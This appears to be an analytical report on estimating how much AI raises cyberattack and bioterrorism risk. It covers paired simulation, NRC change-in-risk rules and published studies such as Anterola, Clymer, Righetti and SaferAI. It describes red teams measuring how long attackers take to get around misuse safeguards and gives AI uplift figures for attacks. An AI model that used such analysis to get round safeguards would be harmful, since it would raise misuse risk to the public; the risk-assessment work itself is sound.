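A ratio doesn't show whether a risk is large. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment for high blood pressure that multiplies the five-year risk of a stroke by 0.6, whether a patient's baseline risk is 1.5 percent or 20 percent. Doctors would have to treat 167 patients at the lower baseline risk to prevent one stroke, but only 13 at the higher. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies in which the choice between relative and absolute figures affected how likely doctors were to treat patients.

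A limit on absolute risk, such as a maximum number of expected deaths a year, therefore requires an estimate of the consequence. Anterola and colleagues compare the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks with a benchmark of $1 billion, a figure from California's law on frontier AI. Their illustrative estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. (The law's figure applies to damage from a single incident, so they use it only as a rough reference for a yearly total.)

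Their estimate scales with the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI, which they put at $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end of that interval, public access would still add about $14 billion, so the conclusion that public access exceeds the benchmark doesn't depend on a precise figure for the baseline harm.

The estimated cost of cybercrime without AI matters more if the developer gives only vetted users access to the model. Anterola and colleagues calculate that such a restriction would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep it below $1 billion. If cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion instead of $500 billion, the restriction would have to cut the added harm to about 0.7 percent. A restriction that cut the added harm to 1 percent would meet the $1 billion limit on the lower estimate but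 not on the higher one, although its effect relative to public access would be the same.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that would depend on how much AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack, for example by a factor of two, once experts have supplied the necessary estimates. They do not estimate the number of attacks or the deaths from a successful one. The trigger does not require predicting deaths, but an increase from 1 to 2 in a million would count the same as an increase from 1 to 2 in 1,000. For an attack that would kill 100,000 people, the first adds 0.1 expected deaths per attempt and the second adds 100.

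Break-even analysis can reduce how much an analyst needs to know about the consequence. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) examined its use by the US Department of Homeland Security, where both the probabilities and the consequences of attacks are often poorly understood. In one common version, the analyst calculates how likely an attack would have to be for a security measure to pay for itself. A measure that costs $10 million a year and halves the chance of a $1 billion loss breaks even if the chance without the measure is 2 percent a year. The break-even chance still depends on the size of the loss, and falls to 0.4 percent a year if the loss is $5 billion.

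An analyst can also start with the largest acceptable increase in expected deaths and work out how deadly an attack would have to be to exceed it. If a regulator will accept at most one additional expected death a year, and AI raises the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000 without changing its harm, the increase is acceptable only if the attack would kill no more than 10,000 people on average. The analyst then has to judge only whether the average is above 10,000, which may be possible even when estimates range from 100 to 5,000 deaths.

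## Why can the difference between two scenarios be known better than either risk?

Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance of the same attack, first without AI and then with it. The first expert says 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the second says 1 and 2 percent, and the third says 10 and 20 percent. They disagree by a factor of 100 about the risk in either scenario, but they all think AI doubles it.

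Dividing each expert's figure with AI by the same expert's figure without it gives a ratio of 2 every time. An analyst who instead divided the third expert's figure with AI by the first expert's figure without it could conclude that AI multiplies the risk by 200. Dividing the first expert's figure with AI by the third's without it gives 0.02.

### The variance of a difference

Let R₀ be the risk in the baseline scenario and R₁ the risk in the modified one, both uncertain. The variance of their difference is the average of

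((R₁ − E[R₁]) − (R₀ − E[R₀]))².

Multiplying out the square gives

Var(R₁ − R₀) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₀) − 2Cov(R₁, R₀).

If the two risks are independent, their covariance is zero and the difference is more uncertain than either risk. If they tend to be high or low together, their covariance is positive, which reduces the variance of the difference. When both risks have the same variance and their correlation is r, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r) times that of either risk, so the difference is less uncertain than either risk if r is above 0.5.

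An unknown amount added to both risks cancels in their difference, and an unknown factor that multiplies both cancels in their ratio, as with biased estimates from experts. The formula also works for ratios if the analyst uses the logarithms of the risks, because ln(R₁/R₀) = ln R₁ − ln R₀.

### A baseline uncertain by a factor of 27

Suppose the baseline risk is lognormal with a median of 10 expected deaths a year, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. AI multiplies this risk by an uplift that is independent of the baseline and also lognormal, with a median of 2 and a log standard deviation of 0.3.

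| | Median | 90 percent range | Factor each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 10 deaths a year | 0.4 to 270 | 27 |
| Risk with AI | 20 deaths a year | 0.7 to 560 | 28 |
| Ratio, same baseline draw in both scenarios | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Ratio, independent draws | 2 | 0.02 to 215 | 108 |

The variance of ln R₀ is 2² = 4, and the variance of ln R₁ is 4 + 0.3² = 4.09. Their covariance is 4, because both include the baseline. The variance of the log ratio is therefore 4.09 + 4 − 8 = 0.09, which is the variance of the log uplift alone. An analyst who samples the two risks independently omits the covariance and gets 8.09 instead.

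With paired draws, there is a 1 percent chance that AI reduces the risk, but with independent draws that chance appears to be 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is wrong, and more simulation runs would not correct it, because independent draws allow the same baseline to be 0.4 deaths a year in one scenario and 270 in the other.

The ratio of the average risks is about 2.1 whether the draws are paired or independent, because each average depends on only one scenario. But the average of the ratios from individual draws is 2.1 when they are paired and 114 when they are independent.

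### Common random numbers

The method of common random numbers runs both scenarios on the same draws of every parameter they share. In each run, the analyst draws the shared parameters once and calculates the baseline risk. The analyst then draws any parameters specific to the change, such as the uplift, calculates the modified risk using the same shared values, and records the difference or ratio between the two risks.

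The method comes from simulations of systems such as queues and warehouses, where it mainly saves computing time. Sampling two queues independently gives the right average difference in waiting time, but with more random error than pairing them does. If a change raised every result by 10 percent, independent sampling would need 221 times as many runs to estimate the average difference with the same precision. In a risk model, pairing also matters because the unknown baseline has only one true value, so using different values for it in the two scenarios misrepresents what the analyst knows.

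*Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) gives conditions under which the method is certain to reduce the variance of a difference. The main condition is that raising any random number moves both results in the same direction. If the random numbers are also independent of one another, the covariance between the two results cannot be negative. A simulator can help meet the main condition by treating each random number as a percentile, so that a higher number always gives a higher value.

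Glasserman and Yao also showed that the method works especially well when similar inputs lead to similar results. If the two systems are close enough, the best way to assign the random numbers is to use each one for the same purpose in both.

Simulations of events over time can break these conditions. When several types of customer share a queue, a small delay can change who is served first and so what happens next. Glasserman and Yao advise checking what happens when events change order. In a model of a cyberattack, for example, a slightly faster attacker might finish just before the defender installs a patch.

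Using the same random numbers for both scenarios can also make the estimated difference less precise. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, simulated a typical inventory system in which this made the results of two policies negatively correlated, which increased the variance of the difference. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* (1975) describes a similar problem when simulators combine the method with antithetic variates, which pair each draw with its opposite, such as the 90th percentile with the 10th. It recommends a few pilot runs to see which technique works best.

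A risk model should sometimes keep paired draws even when the losses in the two scenarios are negatively correlated. Suppose a company doesn't know whether 20 or 80 percent of its computers run old software, and thinks the two equally likely. Without AI, attackers can break into only the old machines, and the loss is $2 million if the share is 20 percent and $8 million if it is 80 percent. With AI, they can break into only the new ones, and the two losses are reversed. Paired draws use the same share in both scenarios, so the difference is either plus or minus $6 million. Its variance is 36, and it really is more uncertain than either risk. Independent draws give a variance of 18, but only by including cases that cannot happen, such as a loss of $2 million in both scenarios.

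### Judging a nuclear plant by the change in its risk

The NRC has judged licence changes by differences of this kind since 1998, when it first issued Regulatory Guide 1.174. Under the current version, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a plant owner who requests a change estimates its effect on the yearly frequencies of core damage and of a large early release. In a large early release, radioactive material escapes rapidly before emergency measures such as evacuation can protect people nearby.

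| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers it even if the owner has not calculated the total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release |
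| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

A change must meet both sets of guidelines. The NRC treats their boundaries as approximate, and it also considers safety margins and whether the plant keeps several layers of protection.

The NRC uses large early release frequency as a substitute for an individual's risk of dying soon after an accident, and core damage frequency as a substitute for the risk of dying from cancer later. Plant owners may propose to calculate these health risks directly, but they would then have to model what happens to people outside the plant, which adds assumptions and uncertainty.

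Using two classes of event reveals some changes in severity that a single class would miss. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year, and 5 percent of core damage accidents lead to a large early release. A change to the containment building raises that share to 7 percent. The core damage frequency stays the same, but the frequency of a large early release rises from 1 to 1.4 in a million a year. The increase of 4 in 10 million puts the request in the middle row of the table. The method still holds the harm fixed within each class, so it would not detect a change that made every large early release deadlier.

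Estimating a change in risk can also require less knowledge of the plant. The NRC expects owners to address fewer model uncertainties when a decision depends only on the change in risk and the proposed change affects only part of the plant. For example, suppose an owner wants to test some pumps less often. If this has no effect on how the plant withstands earthquakes, an error in the earthquake model shifts the estimated core damage frequency by the same amount under both test schedules, so it cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

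The total matters for larger increases because a small change can still be unacceptable at a plant that is already too dangerous. Even for the smallest increases, the NRC wants the owner to focus on reducing the total core damage frequency if it appears to be well above 1 in 10,000. The NRC also tracks the combined effect of successive changes, since ten increases of 9 in 10 million add up to nearly 1 in 100,000.

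The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory allow larger increases and still protect the public adequately. It chose a stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would let owners use these measures to approve some changes themselves. The rule would limit the increase in core damage frequency to 5 in 10 million and the increase in large early releases to 5 in 100 million, with the same caps on the totals as in the table, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' letter on the *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The committee supported the approach but warned that owners would have little guidance on judging whether enough layers of protection remain. It recommended that NRC staff check this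 in early audits. The NRC aimed to have its commissioners review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### Processes with and without AI, side by side

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposed comparing the same process with no AI, AI in some stages, and AI in every stage where it is feasible. The example is an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In the partial case, robots take over the picking, which makes it faster on average but brings a 2 percent chance of a very long delay.

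Data on AI failures are scarce, so Perrier suggests starting with "lookalike" distributions from similar processes, such as older kinds of automation. The analyst can add a small chance of extreme failure and update the distribution as data arrive.

Perrier simulated the business with two models. One links the stages with a copula. The other is a Markov chain, in which the process moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. The figures are total costs or delays in arbitrary units, and the two models use different scales.

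| | Copula: average | Copula: average of worst 5% | Markov chain: average | Markov chain: average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.0 | 50.5 | 39.6 | 129.8 |
| AI picking only | 10.9 | 44.8 | 40.4 | 165.6 |
| AI in all three stages | 11.8 | 63.1 | 43.9 | 210.8 |

Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average but makes rare failures worse. The copula model supports the claim about the average, but in the Markov chain the average rises with AI. Both models show worse extremes when AI handles every stage, but Perrier assumed from the start that AI would occasionally fail badly. The simulations show how to make such a comparison, but they are not evidence about how risky AI is.

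The procedure does not require the three cases to share random draws, although this would be easy in the copula model. The analyst could draw one set of percentiles for each simulated day and convert them to times using each case's own distributions. On a day at the 80th percentile for picking time, picking would take about 13 units of time without AI and about 10 with robots. This assumes that a slow day for human pickers would also be slow for robots, which is plausible if the cause is a rush of orders, but not if it is staff illness or a faulty camera.

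### Parameters that only look shared

Pairing makes a comparison look too precise if it treats a parameter as the same in both scenarios when it is not. In the example with the lognormal baseline, suppose the modified scenario has its own baseline value, which is as uncertain as the original and closely related to it. The variance of the log ratio is then 0.09 + 8(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the logarithms of the two values.

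| Correlation between the two baseline values | 90 percent range of the ratio, each way | Chance that AI reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same value) | 1.6 times | 1% |
| 0.99 | 2.0 times | 5% |
| 0.95 | 3.2 times | 16% |
| 0.9 | 4.7 times | 23% |
| 0.5 | 28 times | 37% |
| 0 (independent) | 108 times | 40% |

Even a correlation of 0.95 doubles the width of the range in each direction. The more uncertain the baseline is, the more the result depends on the two values being exactly equal.

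Pairing can also centre the range on the wrong number. Suppose defenders stop 90 percent of attacks in the baseline scenario, and the analyst uses the same figure for the scenario with AI. If AI helps attackers avoid detection and defenders then stop only 80 percent, twice as many attacks get through. With the uplift of 2 from other causes, the true ratio is 4, outside the paired range of 1.2 to 3.3. Holding the consequence fixed can cause the same error. Using one draw of the harm in both scenarios cancels it from the ratio, so the simulation cannot be used to check whether the harm has changed.

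The relationship between parameters can change even if each one keeps the same distribution. Perrier suggests that robots might be less affected by forecasting errors than human pickers, while errors in AI forecasts might make AI picking worse. Suppose each of two stages fails 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, they fail together once in 10,000 runs. If the same AI system handles both stages and every failure affects both, they fail together once in 100. An analyst who assumed independence in both scenarios would miss this hundredfold increase.

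An analyst who doubts that a parameter is the same in both scenarios can draw its baseline value once and multiply it by a separate change factor in the modified scenario. A change factor with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.5 allows the parameter to be up to about 2.3 times higher or lower. In the lognormal example, this widens the range of the ratio from 1.6 times either way to 2.6 times, compared with 108 times for independent draws. If the change is expected to go in one direction, as with the defenders who stop fewer attacks, the change factor's median should differ from 1.

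## Which AI risk studies hold the harm fixed, and how do they justify it?

In most published estimates of how much AI adds to a risk, researchers let AI change how many people attack or how often they succeed, but hold the harm fixed. They usually treat this as a simplification and offer little evidence that AI leaves the harm unchanged. The studies differ in how much else they hold fixed, from everything except one step of an attack to almost nothing.

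### Changing one step of an attack

The pilot study in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the narrowest comparison. In its scenario, criminals use targeted phishing emails to break into a large American company. The scenario has six components: the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chances of getting in, of deploying malware and of achieving the group's aims, and the damage from a successful attack. The experts estimated only the chance of deploying malware, assuming the group had already got in.

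The researchers told the experts that this chance was 25 percent without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They then showed the experts hacking exercises from Cybench, a test of AI models' skills, and asked for each exercise what the chance would be if it were the hardest one a model could solve. The answers were 30 to 35 percent for the models of early 2025 and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. The second range is now the relevant one, because Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93 percent in July 2026.

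If the other five components stay the same, the risk ratio is 1.2 to 1.4 for the early 2025 models and 1.6 to 2.6 for a model that solves nearly all of Cybench. Murray and colleagues do not claim this, and stress that they evaluated only one component. They did not ask about damage, so their study is not evidence for or against holding damage fixed.

Even the success rates of the later steps may not stay fixed. Suppose 100 groups have got in. Without AI, 25 of them deploy malware and 10 of those achieve their aims. With AI, 35 deploy malware. If the 10 additional groups are as capable as the rest, four of them achieve their aims, which brings the total to 14 and the ratio to 1.4. If they are less capable and only two do, the total is 12 and the ratio is 1.2. AI could also help with the later steps, which would raise the ratio.

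Some experts argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill and would therefore gain a lot from a capable model. If so, AI changes the mix of successful attackers, and the average damage may fall. Other experts thought the exercises were too tidy to be much evidence about real attacks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misunderstood what was asked.

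### Holding attempts and damage fixed

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a hypothetical AI developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse below a set limit. They do not estimate any real risk.

In their model, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time t attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after that much time. The yearly risk is

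R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. Only p(t) changes between scenarios. An AI assistant raises the chance of success for a given amount of time, and safeguards lower it again because attackers have to spend some of that time getting around them. The developer measures this delay by paying a red team to try to defeat the safeguards.

In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year, and each successful attempt kills 1,000 people. Half of the attackers give up after three months and the other half after six.

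| | Chance of success in 3 months | Chance of success in 6 months | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1% | 3% | 200 |
| AI assistant without safeguards | 4% | 10% | 700 |
| AI assistant with safeguards | 1% | 4% | 250 |

Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a 4 percent chance from three months to six. This reduces the expected deaths the assistant adds from 500 a year to 50.

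Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI affects risk only through the time an attacker needs. They write that some of their assumptions are false but that all of them "can be made conservative", meaning that they can be made to overstate the risk.

A developer who tries to be cautious by using a single high value for damage, D, can still underestimate the added risk. Suppose the AI assistant also raises the deaths from a successful attack from 1,000 to 2,000. The risk with safeguards is then 500 deaths a year and the baseline is still 200, so the assistant adds 300. A developer who used 2,000 for both scenarios would calculate 500 − 400 = 100, a third of the true increase, because the higher figure also doubles the baseline being subtracted. To get 300, the developer would have to use a different D for each scenario or raise the single value to 6,000.

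Limiting the model to one kind of attacker and one kind of attack makes the fixed damage figure more plausible. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and the developer has to show separately that the assistant does not add much risk in other ways. Limiting the model this way rules out a shift between novices and experts, for example, but not differences among novices, since a novice who works on an attack for six months may do more harm than one who would have stopped after three.

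### Ten kinds of cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues allow both the number of attempts and the chance of success to change. For each kind of cyberattack, they write the harm that AI adds as

N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. They acknowledge that AI could change any of the three. In their main calculation they hold h fixed, and they suggest using the full equation to check how much the result changes if h varies.

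Their baseline of $500 billion a year comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined three sources. Two are victim surveys, one of British businesses and one of individual Americans, which they scaled up to the whole world. The third is global spending on cybersecurity. The total covers direct losses and the costs of response and defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. For comparison, Americans and others reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

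They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. Four of the ten are shown here.

| Kind of attack | Attempts without AI | Attempts added by AI | Success rate without AI | Success rate of added attempts | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 10% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
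| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 17% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 50% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |

The ten kinds together make up the estimate of about $68 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues use a very low success rate for added attacks on infrastructure because they expect AI to attract less skilled people to such attacks, most of whom would fail.

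Treating the ten kinds of attack separately avoids a large error, because AI changes the mix of attacks. In these figures, AI increases the number of successful attacks by about 23 percent but the harm by only 14 percent, because the less harmful kinds grow the most. An analyst who multiplied the additional successes by the average harm of all successful attacks would estimate the added harm at about $113 billion, which is two thirds too high.

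Separating the attacks doesn't show that AI leaves the harm from each kind unchanged, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. If AI made every successful attack 12 percent more harmful, including those that would have happened anyway, the added harm would double, and if it made them 12 percent less harmful, the increase would disappear. The effect is this large because the baseline harm is more than seven times the estimated increase.

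The higher success rates also apply only to the attempts that AI adds. If people who already commit these crimes used AI to reach the same rates, the added harm would rise by about $97 billion.

### Is the cybercrime estimate conservative?

Anterola and colleagues consider their estimate conservative about the number of attacks because they treat added attempts as a percentage of existing ones. If AI systems can run attacks by themselves, the number may depend on what the systems can do rather than on how many criminals there are. They don't consider the model conservative overall, since it already includes higher success rates.

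It also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other common attacks, where they judge AI defences to be most mature. If those defences prevented half of that harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion, still far above the $1 billion benchmark. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and they do not discuss whether fixing the harm per success raises or lowers it.

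Measured AI capability also has a fairly small effect on the estimate. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives the 60 percent success rate for attacks on large companies. Those attacks account for $18 billion of the added harm. A model that never completed the simulation would still add $49.9 billion by the same method, because the other figures are the researchers' judgements.

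Including defence costs in the baseline creates a further problem. The formula assumes that only successful attacks cause losses, but companies pay for cybersecurity whether or not anyone attacks them. Because the losses assigned to the ten kinds of attack add up to the full $500 billion, they include that spending, so 10 percent more successful attacks would imply 10 percent more spending on defence. If defence made up 40 percent of the baseline and did not change, the added harm would be about $41 billion instead of $68 billion. Companies might well spend more on defence in response to AI, but that increase would need a separate estimate.

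### Why the same method gives no number for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues can compare cybercrime estimates with incident reports, surveys and tests on simulated networks. The number of sophisticated biological attacks by modern terrorists is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no records to check those estimates against.

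They also found no test of AI models that covers a whole attack, has been validated by several organisations and is still hard enough to distinguish between models. Anthropic's trials come closest. People using one Claude model scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and people using a later model scored 1.97 times as high. But the scores measure the quality of written protocols, so a score twice as high does not mean that an attack is twice as likely to succeed, and we can't infer from it how many people the attack would kill.

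### Deaths per epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does give numbers for one narrow case, in which an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with enough education and money to attempt it
- the share who could do the laboratory work
- the share who could carry out the rest of the plan
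- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti compares a baseline with two scenarios. In scenario A, AI gives substantial help with laboratory work and planning. In scenario B, AI or other technology also helps identify more dangerous viruses.

| | Baseline | Scenario A | Scenario B |
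|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |

Righetti holds the deaths per epidemic fixed in scenario A at 2.5 million, a figure from the record of natural epidemics. The help in that scenario enables more people to carry out an attack without changing which viruses they could use. Righetti doesn't hold the deaths fixed in scenario B, because the viruses themselves may be deadlier.

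The assumption in scenario A is reasonable for any one attacker, but the scenario changes the mix of attackers. If we multiply Righetti's central estimates for each group, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about three quarters of attacks in the baseline, but only about a fifth in scenario A. Most of the others have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Righetti uses the same number of deaths per epidemic for every group and suggests that future work could distinguish between the groups, since more skilled attackers might cause deadlier epidemics. If epidemics started by the biologists killed three times as many people on average as those started by the others, the risk ratio for scenario A would be about 4 instead of 7.

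The ratio of 7 also depends on Righetti's assumption that people without a doctorate would be twice as likely to attempt an attack once AI had made success more likely. Without that assumption, the chance of an epidemic would rise about fourfold. Clymer and colleagues exclude this kind of change in behaviour by fixing the number of attempts.

Six experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 percent in the baseline to 0.6 percent in scenario A, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. They may have expected milder epidemics, or the gap may arise because the median answers to the two questions can come from different people. In scenario B, the experts' median chance was four times the baseline,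 and their median for expected deaths was 68,000, almost 14 times the baseline. That fits Righetti's view that this kind of help would make epidemics deadlier.

Righetti's figures for expected deaths are medians from a simulation, which is why they are lower than the product of the two rows above them. The baseline simulation has a 90 percent range of 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the results are roughly lognormal, their average is about four times the median. The correction is similar in scenario A, so the ratio stays close to 7, but the increase in expected deaths is closer to 50,000 a year than to the 12,000 Righetti reports. The difference matters because Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion and compares that amount with OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

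### Defining the event by a number of deaths

Forecasters often avoid estimating the harm by asking about an event with a minimum death toll. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answer was 0.3 percent in the baseline and 1.5 percent if AI models reached certain capabilities. With safeguards on the models and on the sale of synthetic DNA, it was 0.4 percent.

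The threshold ensures that every expert judges the same event in each scenario, and the ratio of 5 is a valid comparison of how often such epidemics would happen. This ratio equals the risk ratio only if the average number of deaths in epidemics above the threshold is the same across scenarios, because an epidemic that kills 100 million people counts the same as one that kills 110,000.

In Righetti's scenario B, the chance of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths is almost nine times the baseline, but expected deaths are 26 times the baseline. An analyst who knew only the probabilities of reaching that threshold in the baseline and in scenario B, and held deaths per epidemic fixed, would underestimate expected deaths in B by two thirds.

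A threshold also leaves out events below it. If AI mainly helped unskilled attackers whose epidemics killed 50,000 people each, the answers to the survey question would not change. Anterola and colleagues note a similar gap between California's frontier AI law, which covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, and their proposed biological trigger, which is meant for far larger attacks. The trigger could miss a rise in smaller attacks that the law already treats as catastrophic.

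Asking experts about several levels of harm, as in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, would give more information. If experts said that AI would multiply the chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 5 but the chance of at least 10 million deaths by 20, the conditional consequence would probably be higher with AI.

### The argument against separating the terms

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, questions whether analysts can change one part of a risk and hold the others fixed. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the formula threat times vulnerability times consequence to organise its discussion of AI, but calls it "a heuristic, and not a literal equation". FAS cites Cox and the National Research Council on how the three terms depend on each other, and notes that the consequences of one event can influence what people do next.

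FAS argues that AI makes the terms harder to separate because it can affect all three at once. It can make attackers more capable and add weaknesses by making systems more complex and harder to understand. It can also worsen the consequences by speeding up events, which leaves people less time to respond, and by letting failures spread between systems that used to be separate.

AI can make the fixed-consequence assumption wrong just by speeding up an attack. Suppose malware infects 100 computers an hour and a company takes two hours to contain it, so a break-in leads to 200 infected computers. If AI makes the malware spread four times as fast and the company still takes two hours, the same break-in leads to 800. The chance of a break-in has not changed, so an analyst who held the damage fixed would calculate a risk ratio of 1 instead of 4.

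FAS cites NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack in which malware spread automatically through connected systems and caused damage far beyond its original target. NotPetya did this without AI, and FAS does not estimate how much AI has changed the harm from such attacks.

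## When does AI change the harm as well as the probability?

AI can make an attack more harmful by helping the attacker do more damage to the same victim or break into a larger one. It can also lower the average harm by drawing in less skilled attackers, and defenders may respond in ways that change both the probability and the harm. Anterola and colleagues left room for such changes in their equation but held the harm per success fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) lets that harm vary.

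### Nine kinds of cyberattack

SaferAI's researchers built a model for each of nine attacks, from amateurs who divert a company's invoices to state spies who steal missile designs. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers estimated each of these factors first without AI and then with it.

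The researchers considered two levels of AI. "State of the art" means AI as of October 2025, when the best scores they used were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench, which tests whether AI can find real software flaws. "Saturated" means an AI that can solve nearly every task in both. The best models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so the saturated estimates are more relevant for factors the researchers tied to Cybench, including damage in their model of ransomware attacks on small companies.

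Human experts estimated AI's effect only for that model. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each of ten factors and five levels of AI capability, the nine gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers.

For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They also tried this on the ransomware model, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 percent lower. The simulated estimates may therefore understate how much AI changes the harm.

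### How much the damage changes in one model

The simulated experts' figures for ransomware against small companies show what holding the damage fixed would have missed.

| Most likely value | Without AI | State of the art | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |

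The chance of success is the product of the published values for each step of the attack. The damage is the cost of recovery, plus the ransom in the share of cases where the victim pays.

Multiplying the four rows gives a risk ratio of about 2.5 for the state of the art and 5.7 for saturated AI. With the damage fixed at $815,000, the ratios would be 2.2 and 4.9, which are 11 and 14 percent too low. (These are products of most likely values, so they only approximate the ratios of expected losses.)

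The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did. They also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, especially for more capable AI. Damage, which other studies hold fixed, is therefore one of the factors experts agree on least.

### Dividing the credit

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to work out how much each factor contributes to the increase in risk. They applied the method to the logarithm of the risk ratio, rather than to variance as in an earlier section. This logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the four uplifts, so each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of its own uplift, whatever order the factors change in.

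For the state-of-the-art column above, the logarithms are 0.18 for the number of groups (20 percent of the total), 0.07 for attempts (8 percent), 0.54 for the chance of success (59 percent) and 0.12 for damage (13 percent). The published shares differ somewhat because the researchers used averages instead of most likely values. They also divided by the sum of the absolute values, so a factor that falls gets a negative share.

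No single factor dominates across the nine models. The factor that matters most in one model can be unimportant in another or even reduce the risk, although the number of attempts is never the largest contributor. An analyst therefore cannot assume that AI acts mainly through probability in a new scenario just because it did so in this one. The method multiplies the factors' separate averages, so it does not capture changes in how the factors are related.

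Some of the reductions may not be real. With state-of-the-art AI, the expected loss rose in seven models but fell in two (espionage and ransomware against large companies). The simulated experts said the losses fell because unreliable AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even when the typical value rises. Suppose the baseline damage is lognormal with a median of $100,000 and a log standard deviation of 1, which gives a mean of $165,000. If the estimate with AI has a median of $110,000 but a log standard deviation of only 0.2, its mean is $112,000. The average damage appears to fall by about a third, although the typical damage rises by a tenth.

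### More damage to the same victim

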